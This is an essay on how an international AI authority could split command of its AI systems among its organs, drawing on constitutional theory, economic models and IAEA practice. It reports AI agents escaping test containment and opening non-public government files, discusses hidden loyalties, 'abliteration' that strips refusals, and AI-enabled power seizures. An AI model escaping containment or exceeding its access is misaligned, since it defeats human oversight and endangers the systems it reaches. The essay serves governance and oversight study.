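# Dividing an International AI Authority's Systems Among Its Council, Member States, Courts and Secretariat

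## The authority, its four organs and what it means for an AI system to answer to one

An international AI authority would be a body that states create by treaty to govern the most advanced AI systems, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. It would set rules, verify that companies and governments follow them, and enforce them when somebody does not. No such authority exists, though heads of government began to raise the idea in speeches during 2026. Unlike the IAEA, the authority would probably need powerful AI to do its work, because people cannot read the activity logs of thousands of software agents as fast as the agents produce them. Whoever controlled the authority's AI systems would have a great deal of power over the authority, and through it over the states that created it.

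How much power the authority holds depends on what kind of authority it is. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares three regimes. Under non-proliferation, states try to keep the technology from spreading. Under verification, they agree on limits and check one another. Under an international monopoly, a shared body alone would develop the most dangerous systems. The paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, so it suggests that the monopoly deserves another look, as many scholars and policymakers thought in the early nuclear era. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell which regime is most feasible. The monopoly makes it hardest to decide who commands the authority's AI, because the authority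 would own the strongest systems in the world and not just the tools for inspecting other people's.

### Why states are discussing it now

The immediate cause is a run of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) got out of their test environments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a later review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes both cases. Several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, then called for slower development, as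 The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask the member states of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre likened this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway,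 Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Twenty-two leaders signed at the start, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, did not, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain and France were missing as well. The appeal binds nobody. It leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds and the testing regime, and it sets up no agency. It is also silent on enforcement, so the institution that Norway and Finland have in mind is weaker than the authority this subject is about. (At the other end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has published treaty text of its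 own, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the site If Anyone Builds It.)

Britain and France signed the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, a voluntary statement by governments and AI companies that President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments on the first day. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and he argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

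The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and early warning of serious incidents. On institutions, they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA also thinks the declaration lacks enforcement.

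By the start of December 2026, the September appeal had not been put into effect, but others had taken up parts of it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it in September, and at a summit in Barbados on 23 November he asked states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for AI risk. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants the framework within a year and with independent oversight. On 1 December, European Union ministers called for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December, meant to build support for a larger dialogue in May 2027.

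The opposition is just as visible. At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's asked for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. (CNews reports 42 abstentions, and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47.) The United States and the European Union both objected to it, even though the president of the European Commission had signed the call for an international institution two months before. Much of the dispute was over clauses on sharing technology and preventing its monopolisation. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on an earlier UN agreement on digital policy, told Goldberg, in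 *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that some developing countries suspected that talk of "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. States this distrustful will want to know who would command an authority's AI systems before they agree to create it.

### The four organs

Most international organisations split their work in roughly the same way, whatever names they use. Four deciding parts, or organs, matter here.

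The **council** is a small group of states that meets often and makes the urgent political decisions, such as whether a country has broken its obligations and what to do about it. At the IAEA, this is the 35-member Board of Governors.

The **member states** act together through an assembly in which every state has a seat. It usually meets about once a year, approves the budget and elects some or all of the council.

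The **courts** settle disputes about what the treaty means, and some, such as the Court of Justice of the European Union, can also strike down another organ's acts. The IAEA has no court of its own, and its statute sends disputes that negotiation cannot settle to the International Court of Justice.

The **secretariat** is the permanent staff under a director-general. It carries out the inspections, writes the reports, keeps the files and runs the computers.

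The IAEA's procedure for a suspected violation shows how these parts depend on one another. Inspectors, who belong to the secretariat, report to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board judges whether the state has failed to comply and, if it has, reports the matter to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board makes the decision, but bases it largely on what the secretariat gives it. Lawfare notes that the IAEA and the similarly structured Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons are often proposed as models for AI, and warns that both have limitations.

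The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for AI itself from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, closely matches the four organs. It suggests a council for key political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor implementation, a laboratory for joint AI research and an adjudication mechanism for disputes. The council and the adjudicators correspond directly to two of the organs above, and the agency does much of what a secretariat does. The laboratory poses a problem because the people who build the models start out holding the means of controlling them, so the organ that supervises the laboratory would gain an advantage over the others.

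"The member states" can also mean two things. As an organ of the authority, they are the assembly, which decides by vote and could have one AI system working for it. A state acting alone is a member with its own rights, its own ministry and experts, and perhaps its own AI system, and it is free to refuse cooperation or to leave. It is not obvious who would speak for a state in either role. A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal observes that the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, works because its members hold roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the ones that exist cannot investigate or punish companies. An assembly of delegates with such uneven backing might have trouble supervising an AI system that is supposed to work for it.

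### What makes an AI system answer to someone

The person or body whose instructions an AI system is built to follow is its principal. Naming a principal in a treaty is easy. Whether the system really answers to that principal depends on five practical matters, which work as levers of command:

1. **Whose instructions the system accepts.** Developers train a model to give weight to some sources of instructions over others, and the people who deploy it add standing orders and decide which accounts can reach it. A judge who can log in and ask questions may still be working under standing orders that somebody else wrote.
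2. **Who holds the weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model for their own ends. A stolen or leaked copy stays out: as Biometric Update puts it, weights that have left a provider's control "cannot be recalled".
3. **Who can retrain it.** Further training changes the weights, and with them what the system does, what it refuses and whose orders it gives priority to. The changes need not be visible to a user. Cheaper methods exist too. The companies that signed the Paris declaration acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's internals so that it stops refusing requests.
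4. **Who runs its computers.** The operator of the machines can see what goes in and what comes out, unless something prevents it. It can also slow the system down, feed it altered documents or quietly put a different model in its place.
5. **Who can switch it off.** This covers a full shutdown and also lesser measures, such as suspending some users.

These levers differ in strength. Anyone who holds the weights and enough computers can retrain a copy and give it any instructions they like, so holding both gives them most of the other levers too. The right to give instructions is the weakest on its own, because it lasts only as long as the people with the other levers honour it. An outsider who holds only the off switch can stop a system but cannot make it serve them, so off switches could give organs some control over each other's systems without letting them take those systems over.

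A government can also cut off access to an AI system it doesn't own if it has legal power over the company that runs it. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including users with no part in the problem, for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. An authority that rented its AI from a company could lose access in the same way. If it ran the models itself on servers in one member state, that state might be able to cut off its access too. In the Paris declaration, developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", which is sensible for public safety but leaves the developers in charge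 of shutdown.

An AI system fully answers to an organ when that organ holds all five levers and nobody else can use them without its consent. An organ's system is a system, or a group of copies, that answers only to that organ. In practice, organs will command their systems to varying degrees, and how an organ might protect each lever is a separate technical problem.

### The problem and the proposal

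Suppose the authority buys one AI system, installs it in the secretariat's data centre and gives the council, the assembly, the courts and the staff a login each. This could happen without any plot, because it is the cheapest arrangement and the secretariat has the engineers. The council then uses the system to summarise evidence of violations, the courts use it to research the law, and the assembly uses it to go through the accounts. The secretariat alone holds the weights, installs the updates, runs the machines and can turn the system off for any of the others.

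If that office, or whoever gains control of it, wants a particular outcome, it can slant what each organ reads. The council might never learn of a violation by a friendly state, and the auditors might see nothing wrong in the accounts. The states would also struggle to remove the authority, because the evidence for suspending it, and perhaps the means of enforcing the suspension, would come through systems the office commands. The organs would still meet and vote, but they would have lost their power.

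The proposed remedy is to divide the authority's functions among separate AI systems, each answering to only one organ (the council, the member states, the courts or the secretariat). More than one organ would have to agree to any important act, so that nobody could take over the authority by taking over a single office.

Dividing the authority's AI systems among its four organs borrows from the separation of powers in national constitutions, where each branch can check the others by stopping, reviewing or undoing what they do. Whether this would work for AI systems depends on two questions. The first is whether the checks would hold, because the four systems might share the same flaws, or one organ might gradually gain command of another's system. The second is what happens if they do hold, because the organs might block each other until nothing gets decided, or make deals at the expense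 of the states they are supposed to serve. No such authority exists to observe, so the evidence on both questions has to come from constitutional theory, economics, the record of existing international organisations and recent experiments with AI agents.

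## Why dividing power is supposed to restrain it

Giving each organ its own AI system extends an old argument about kings and parliaments to AI staff. Its best-known source is Book XI of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), by the French magistrate and writer Montesquieu. He thought that people who hold power tend to abuse it until something stops them, and that only another power can stop them. He distinguished between making laws, carrying them out, and judging people under them. A ruler who both makes and enforces the laws can make oppressive ones and enforce them oppressively. A judge who also makes the laws can decide people's cases however he likes.

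Montesquieu wanted these powers to have some control over each other. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the origins of the American system, notes that he wanted the executive to be able to veto laws and the legislature to be able to impeach the executive. Forty years later, James Madison relied on this point when he defended the draft constitution of the United States in *The Federalist*, a series of essays that he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay. Critics complained that the draft mixed the branches' powers, since the president could veto laws and the Senate had a say over treaties and judges. Madison replied in Federalist 47 that Montesquieu accepted branches having partial control over each other's acts, and had only objected to the same people holding the *whole* power of two branches.

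In Federalist 48 he further argued that the branches would not stay separate without such control. He called written limits on each branch "parchment barriers" that would not stop a strong branch. The early state constitutions gave him examples. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Separation of Powers* describes Pennsylvania's, which gave executive power to a council with no veto. The state's single-chamber assembly repeatedly took over the work of the other two branches. New York and Massachusetts created executives strong enough to resist their legislatures.

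### What a check needs

Dividing power can mean separating functions, so that each body does one kind of work, or giving each body some power to stop the others. People often confuse the two. Magill (2000), in *The Real Separation in Separation of Powers Law*, argues that separating functions does not give bodies the power to stop each other, and that there are reasons to separate functions that have nothing to do with balancing power. For example, specialists may do better work. Liberty Fund's *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, a chapter by the political scientist M. J. C. Vile, states more bluntly that separation on its own has "uniformly failed" as a basis for stable government, and so constitutions have combined it with checks and balances.

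An AI authority could easily make this mistake. Suppose the courts get a system that is excellent at treaty law, the assembly gets one that reads accounts, and the secretariat gets one that analyses inspection data. This divides the labour sensibly, but none of them gains the power to stop the others. If the courts' system cannot access the inspection data, the judges will still have to accept the secretariat's version of events.

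In Federalist 51, Madison explains what a real check requires. Each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Judges are an exception because the other branches appoint them, and Madison relied on permanent tenure to make them independent afterwards. Each branch also needs the means to resist the others, in proportion to the danger. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so the constitution split it into two chambers and gave the president a veto. Hamilton wrote in Federalist 78 that courts have neither force nor will, only judgement. Finally, the people in each branch need a personal motive to use those means. Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that an official who wants to keep his own power will defend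 the powers of his office.

Madison's ideas of will and means apply fairly directly to AI systems. Whoever can retrain a system or cut its computing budget has the kind of hold over it that Madison feared one branch could gain over another through appointments and salaries. Motive is harder to carry over, because an AI system built to follow a court's instructions has no career and no pride in the institution, and it would be reckless to train it to want power for itself. The motive has to come from the judges, who must want to know when the council has exceeded its powers and be willing to act on what their system finds, and they may not be. Members of a legislature often care more about their party than about their branch, and states could similarly form blocs that cut across the organs.

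### A model with voters and two officeholders

Madison's claim is about incentives, so economists can model it to see when it holds. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, which leaves room for abuse because it cannot spell out what officials must do in every situation. Elections are the main remedy, but the three economists argue that elections are not enough.

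Their model has voters, an executive and a legislature. The officeholders are self-interested and can divert public money to their own purposes, which economists call taking rents. Voters cannot fine or sue them, and can only decide what they expect to get and vote out anyone who delivers less. The question is how much the officeholders take when one person decides everything, when two bodies can each act alone, and when two bodies have to agree.

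A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose the government handles 100 a year, an officeholder who loses an election gets nothing afterwards, and a gain next year is worth 80% of the same gain this year.

A single ruler who controls 100 a year can take it all now and lose the next election, or take a smaller amount *r* every year and stay in office. If she values next year's gain at 0.8 of this year's, taking *r* every year is worth *r* + 0.8*r* + 0.64*r* + ... = 5*r*. She will only hold back if 5*r* is at least 100, so the voters have to let her take 20 a year and keep 80 themselves. More generally, if the total is *Y* and she values next year's gain at a fraction *δ* of this year's, they have to let her take (1 − *δ*)*Y* a year. This result depends on the threat of removal, because a ruler whom the voters can't remove will take 100 every year.

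If the office is split between an executive and a legislature, and each can spend from the treasury without the other's consent, the voters end up with less. When each body normally takes *r*, either could grab the remaining 100 − *r* and leave. To prevent that, 5*r* has to be at least 100 − *r*, which makes *r* about 16.7. Each body takes less than the single ruler did, but together they take 33.3, and the voters' share falls from 80 to 66.7. The voters now have to pay two bodies not to empty the same treasury. Persson, Roland and Tabellini had already called this a "common pool" problem in *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), and warned that separation can harm voters if it creates one.

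The third arrangement makes the bodies depend on each other. In the 1997 model, the executive decides how much tax to raise and the legislature decides how to spend it. Suppose each body also has a fixed allowance of 5 a year. An executive that raises an extra 90 gains nothing, because the legislature will keep the extra money and both will then lose the election. The legislature would like the money but has no power to raise it. So each body takes only its allowance, and the voters keep the 90.

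This arrangement needs both the requirement of consent and the conflict of interest. Without the requirement of consent, the common-pool problem returns. The conflict disappears if the two bodies can make a binding deal to split the 100. Each then gets 50 at once, which is more than the 25 that an allowance of 5 a year is worth. To make the raid unattractive, the voters would have to let the pair take 20 a year, as much as the single ruler took, so two bodies that collude are no better for voters than one. The 1996 paper concludes that parliamentary systems, where the legislature chooses the government, need appointment rules that prevent collusion, and it advises voters to tie the weaker body's interests to their own.

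Persson and his co-authors find that checks help voters get information, which makes sense if each body has a reason to expose what the other would hide. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, which presents a later model, finds that voters rely less on elections to reward or punish a president who faces checks inside the government. Elections are a blunt way to do this, as are the options that states in an AI authority would have, such as leaving or withholding money. States might use these options less if the authority's organs restrained each other.

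In such an authority, the states would take the place of the voters. The organs could divert influence more than money, for example by going easy on a friendly government or getting early use of the strongest models. The fit is imperfect because some states would also sit on the council, making them both voters and officeholders. But the common pool result, the most useful part of the model for this subject, still applies. Suppose each of the four organs had its own AI system that could order a company's data centre to shut down. A state that wanted to hurt a rival would then need to win over only one organ. Dividing the systems without requiring joint consent could therefore be worse than having one system under one office.

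### When division works against the public

Brennan and Hamlin (1994) are more sceptical in *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers*. They observe that almost everybody supports the doctrine, but few agree on what it requires or how it is supposed to protect anyone. In their simple model of voters, a legislature and an executive, dividing government by function works systematically against the voters.

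A textbook case from economics shows how this can happen even when two bodies must both consent. In it, every boat on a river must pass two toll stations, and 100 − *P* boats make the trip when the tolls add up to *P*. A single owner of both stations would charge 50 in total, let 50 boats through and collect 2,500. Two separate owners, each setting the toll that earns him the most given the other's, would charge 33.3 each. A boat would then pay 66.7, only 33 boats would travel, and the owners would collect about 2,200 between them. Both the owners and the boat operators are worse off, because neither owner takes into account the revenue the other loses when he raises his toll.

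A second consent helps voters in the tax model but hurts boats on the river because refusal has different effects. When the executive refuses to raise extra taxes, the public keeps the money, whereas a toll owner who refuses passage closes the river. So it makes sense to require several organs to consent to acts that the states mostly want to prevent, such as a sanction or a change to the authority's own AI. The same requirement is harmful for acts the states need, such as an urgent inspection or a licence for a useful medical system. An organ that can hold up a licence can also demand votes or favours, if not money, in return for its consent.

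Checks may also make officeholders' consent cheaper to buy. In the tax example, a body that takes 5 a year will sell its consent for less than one that takes 20. Rich states could presumably exploit this. Voters do not always value checks. In several Latin American countries they have helped to remove the limits on their presidents, sometimes enthusiastically.

### What changes when the staff are AI systems

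Montesquieu and Madison both assumed that a ruler needs other people. Orders pass through clerks and soldiers who have consciences and families, and who may fear prosecution later. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that this dependence, which even today's dictators share, has been a crucial check on power. It also argues that advanced AI could remove that check. A leader whose staff are AI systems trained to obey him alone, a trait the report calls "singular loyalty", would not need to persuade anyone to carry out his orders.

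The historical cases show that refusing an order can help but doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals delayed the dismissal and made it very public, and Nixon was out of office within a year. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes a more recent case, in which several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. Their refusal probably prevented something worse.

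Some of this resistance is ordinary bureaucratic friction that takes no courage. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who used to work at the US Department of Justice, describes a federal bureaucracy of nearly three million people that no president can really control. Officials delay orders, misread them, or don't know what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks that AI could end this by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. A system trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his likely preferences, including on subjects he has never thought about. Rozenshtein asks whether the friction has been protecting the country, though many people would see removing it as a gain in efficiency.

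O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that leaks and whistleblowers have exposed many American scandals, but AI systems built to keep government secrets will not leak by default. AI systems may also finish an unlawful action before a court can stop it. They argue more broadly that AI as companies now build it is a centralising technology, because data centres and model weights are easier to control than the skills of millions of people. They expect this to favour the executive over Congress and the courts unless somebody acts to prevent it.

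These arguments are about what could happen, and the strongest of them assume AI that can replace officials in every role. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that their scenarios need systems far beyond those of 2025. But even without full replacement, fewer people have to be in on a deception if AI systems do most of an office's reading and drafting.

AI staff could arguably also be easier to watch than people. Forethought points out that AI systems reason in writing and automatically create records, which other AI systems can search for signs of abuse. This would help detect abuse, but only for whoever holds the records.

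Another option is to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse orders that would help somebody seize power. Davidson and his colleagues recommend this but give three reasons it may not be enough. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law is. An AI system usually has less context than a human official, so a leader could give it a false account of events. Anyone who can retrain the system may also be able to remove the rule.

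In an international secretariat, the human check comes from staff of many countries. An inspector who sees a superior bury her findings can resign, talk to colleagues, or tell someone at home. If copies of one AI system write the findings and the director-general's office controls that system, there may be no such inspector. Dividing the authority's AI among its organs is an attempt to restore this check. But the check would then depend on four organs that might refuse instead of hundreds of people, so the failure of any one organ would matter much more.

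### Proposals to give each branch its own AI

In *AGI and the division of powers within government*, an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen imagines an AI that gives better advice on policy and campaigns than human experts but is too expensive or dangerous for everyone to use. He asks, without offering answers, who in government would get to use it. Could the president call it a weapon and decide who else has access? Could the security agencies veto access for a member of Congress? Would an opposition party have the same rights as the government, and could someone found a small party just to get access? Cowen also wonders whether the body that allocates access would become a fourth branch of government.

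Cowen's questions are at least as hard at the international level. A council seat would become far more valuable if it came with a powerful AI adviser, and a state that lost its seat would lose the adviser too. An outvoted state might want to put its own questions to the council's system, and the majority might refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors go furthest towards an answer. They want AI developers and governments to share powerful capabilities among several institutions, including different branches of government, so that no branch becomes too strong. They vary the rule with the danger:

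- The government should not share military capabilities widely, but several government bodies should oversee their development and use.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who defend critical systems, with several parties monitoring how they use them.
- The ability to do AI research should go to a developer's own employees and outside auditors, so that nobody can build hidden loyalties into a system that others are unable to detect.
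- Strategic advice should be widely available. Where that is too risky, it should still go to all political parties and to foreign governments.

The report acknowledges that each extra holder of a dangerous capability is another place from which it can leak or be misused. It accepts some of that risk on the grounds that giving one actor sole access would be worse.

O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar proposal in a research agenda. They suggest that Congress and especially the courts may need AI tools that improve faster than they otherwise would, to keep up with the executive. They also ask whether the executive's AI could comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress without being told to, and whether judges with expert AI of their own would still have a reason to defer to the executive's expertise. That last question applies directly to an authority's council, which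 relies on its secretariat for the facts.

Most of these proposals are about *access*, which gives a branch a better adviser but only the weakest form of control over it. The Davidson report comes close to this point when it discusses a single national AI project. If one project supplied every part of the government, a hidden loyalty or a security flaw in its systems would appear everywhere at once, whereas several projects of similar ability could supply systems that monitor each other. Sharing access therefore keeps one branch from being the only one with the capability, but a branch that wants independence also needs control of its system. Rozenshtein raises a further problem that technology won't solve, which is that Congress and the courts may understand AI perfectly well and still defer to the president.

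### Four conditions for the division to work

The old argument and the newer ones together give four conditions that an authority would have to meet.

1. *Separate command.* Each organ holds all five levers over its own system, against suppliers as well as rival organs. This is Madison's requirement that each branch have a will of its own.
2. *Separate judgement.* The systems can look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions when one of them is wrong. Madison had no need to ask for this, because the members of different branches were different people. Four copies of one model could answer to four organs with perfect loyalty and still make the same mistake.
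3. *Opposed interests.* For any abuse that one organ might gain from, some other organ whose consent it needs stands to lose. If they can share the gains instead, the tax example suggests that the states are no better off than under a single office.
4. *A way to settle disagreement.* The treaty says what happens when an organ refuses, and the answer suits the kind of act at stake. Montesquieu thought that his three powers would naturally come to rest, and that the course of events would force them to move together. An authority that has hours to respond to a dangerous AI system probably can't count on that.

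## Which AI system would do which job, and for whom

Enforcing a rule takes several kinds of work, and AI systems could do a good part of each. Before an authority can divide its AI among the council, the member states, the courts and the secretariat, it has to decide how to cut that work up. There are seven stages:

1. *Making the rules.* For example, how many AI chips may a site hold before its owner has to declare it? An AI system could draft the text and look for loopholes.
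2. *Detecting.* Somebody searches chip sales, electricity data and inspection reports for signs that a state or company has broken a rule.
3. *Finding a breach.* Somebody turns the suspicion into an official judgement.
4. *Authorising a response.* This could be a warning, a surprise inspection or an order to shut down a data centre.
5. *Carrying it out.* Staff or software inspect the site, seal the machines or cut off supplies.
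6. *Reviewing it.* A state that thinks the response was unlawful asks somebody to overturn it.
7. *Auditing the systems.* Somebody examines the logs, standing orders and weights of the AI systems, to check that each one still follows the organ it belongs to. Older treaties have no close equivalent, because nobody can retrain a staff of human inspectors overnight.

The treaty could divide this work by stage, assigning each stage to one organ's system. Or it could give every organ's system the same evidence and have each reach its own conclusion.

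### Dividing the work by stage

The IAEA already works roughly this way, with people rather than AI systems. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, reports of a breach go from the inspectors to the Director General, then to the Board of Governors and on to the Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks the article into steps, including a formal finding by the Board that the state has broken its safeguards obligations (safeguards are the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use). The Board also calls on the state to remedy the breach.

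Other rules govern what happens before and after the finding. The agency can take several steps to get an explanation from the state before it brings its concerns to the Board, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. If the state does not fix the problem, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance to it, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. Safeguards rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) bar the agency from asking a state to stop building or running a main nuclear facility without an explicit decision by the Board.

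An AI authority that copied this pattern would have seven stages and four organs, so some organs would have to handle more than one stage. The secretariat's system could detect violations and help carry out responses. The council's system could weigh the evidence and prepare the council's decisions on breaches and responses. The courts' system could help judges review those decisions, and the assembly's system could draft rules and audit the other systems. Whatever the exact split, the organ that finds a breach should not also hear the appeal, and no organ should be the only auditor of its own system.

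Dividing the systems by stage works well to stop an organ from exceeding its powers. The secretariat can't punish a state on its own suspicion, and the council can't act without producing a decision that the courts can review. This division is also cheap, limits secrets to a few people, and makes it fairly clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The weakness of this division is that each stage depends on the one before. A false accusation is reviewed several more times, although each review relies on the secretariat's file. A violation that the secretariat misses or hides is never reviewed, because the other systems receive nothing to examine. Losing access to sites has the same effect. After the military attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from the country for safety reasons (IAEA 2026). Its Board kept all its powers, but the inspectors could no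 longer supply it with facts from the sites.

The process can also stall after a violation is detected but before the Board reports it. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* discusses a reactor for which the IAEA requested design information in December 2007. Iran ignored the request for well over a year, and the agency concluded that this was inconsistent with Iran's obligations. The article stresses that under the Statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance, which makes reporting a duty. But the duty applies only to non-compliance that the Board has found, so a Board that would rather not report a state can put off the finding. By June 2022 there had been six cases of safeguards non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022). Better detection by AI would not prevent such delays, because the Board's reluctance does not come from a lack of evidence.

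### Sharing the evidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty comes closer to sharing the evidence, though between two states rather than among four organs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would ban the largest AI training runs and track the chips they need. Article III gives the coalition two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates the monitoring.

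The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. It approves surprise inspections, sets policy and adopts the budget. It appoints the Director-General of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. The Council decides by consensus, and if its members don't agree, nothing changes. Each member can veto any decision of the technical body, though in an emergency the Director-General can change some limits for thirty days without the Council's approval.

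Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Each country also runs its own verification effort with its own intelligence agencies. Mid-sized training runs need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. If the technical body missed or covered up a violation, the two rivals might still find it. Scher and colleagues expect that neither country would accept less than its own analysis. They also point out that the IAEA has relied on member states' intelligence, including in the cases of Iran and North Korea.

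The remaining stages mostly go to the Council. A state that suspects another of a violation raises the matter with it directly, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the Council decides whether there has been a violation and what to do about it. The draft provides no court. Article XI borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention but omits its encouragement to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. The draft also has no assembly with powers of its own, so states outside the Council can complain and ask for inspections but cannot overrule it.

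Under the consensus rule, the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own territory. The draft also lets a state with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The Council reviews these afterwards, but a Council member that had carried out a strike would take part in the review and could presumably block a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues chose this design because they think that no agreement can work unless both powers join, that fewer decision-makers can react faster, and that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires. This division of power, though, depends almost entirely on the rivalry between the two governments.

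The articles on the organs, inspections, disputes and protective actions contain no rule about who would command AI systems that work for the coalition. The technical body would probably want such systems, since it would have to go through chip registers, training code and intelligence from many countries. They would presumably end up under the Director-General, who can create and disband the body's divisions. The United States and China could check those systems against their own, while every other member would have to trust the technical body's systems or those of one of these two countries.

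An authority with four organs could share evidence more widely. The secretariat would still collect most of it, but the raw material would go to the other organs' systems at the same time, before anyone had summarised it. Judges can't be neutral in a state's appeal if their AI system helped build the case against that state, so the courts' system could receive a sealed copy and open it only if a case arrived. The systems of the secretariat, the council and the assembly would look for violations.

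Suppose, for illustration, that each of three systems misses 10% of real violations and raises a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites, and that they make mistakes independently. If the authority opens a case whenever any one system flags a site, it misses only 0.1% of violations but wrongly suspects 14% of innocent sites. If it waits until at least two systems flag the site, it misses 2.8% of violations and wrongly suspects 0.7% of innocent sites, which is better on both counts than using a single system.

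The result depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If the three systems are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the numbers go back to 10% and 5%. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) warns that when AI agents review scientific papers, agreement between agents that share a model may be weak evidence. He suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others. An authority could easily adopt the recording rule, which would make it harder for one organ to quietly match its system's answer to another's.

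Even quite different AI systems will all be wrong if they rely on the same forged evidence. This is the argument for collecting some evidence separately, as the American and Chinese agencies would under the draft treaty. An assembly without its own intelligence agency could take reports directly from member states and whistleblowers, so that its system would not depend entirely on the secretariat's evidence.

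Sharing also has drawbacks. Every extra copy of the evidence could leak, and states may hand over less intelligence if three organs will read it instead of one. A suspected state that sits on the council could see the case against it as it develops. Responsibility also becomes less clear, since each organ can assume that the others are looking. When the systems disagree, an organ that wants to do nothing can pick whichever answer suits it.

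### AI agents with a legislature and judges

Several software designs also use the name "separation of powers", for systems in which AI agents do commercial work. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, start from the problem that when agents belonging to many owners work together, the group plans the work, does it and judges the result, and no human can follow what happened. They divide these jobs among three branches:

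- *Agents legislate.* They propose ways to split a job into tasks, debate the proposals and rank them, and a vote counts only if 60% of them take part. The winning proposal becomes a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard for any one party to alter.
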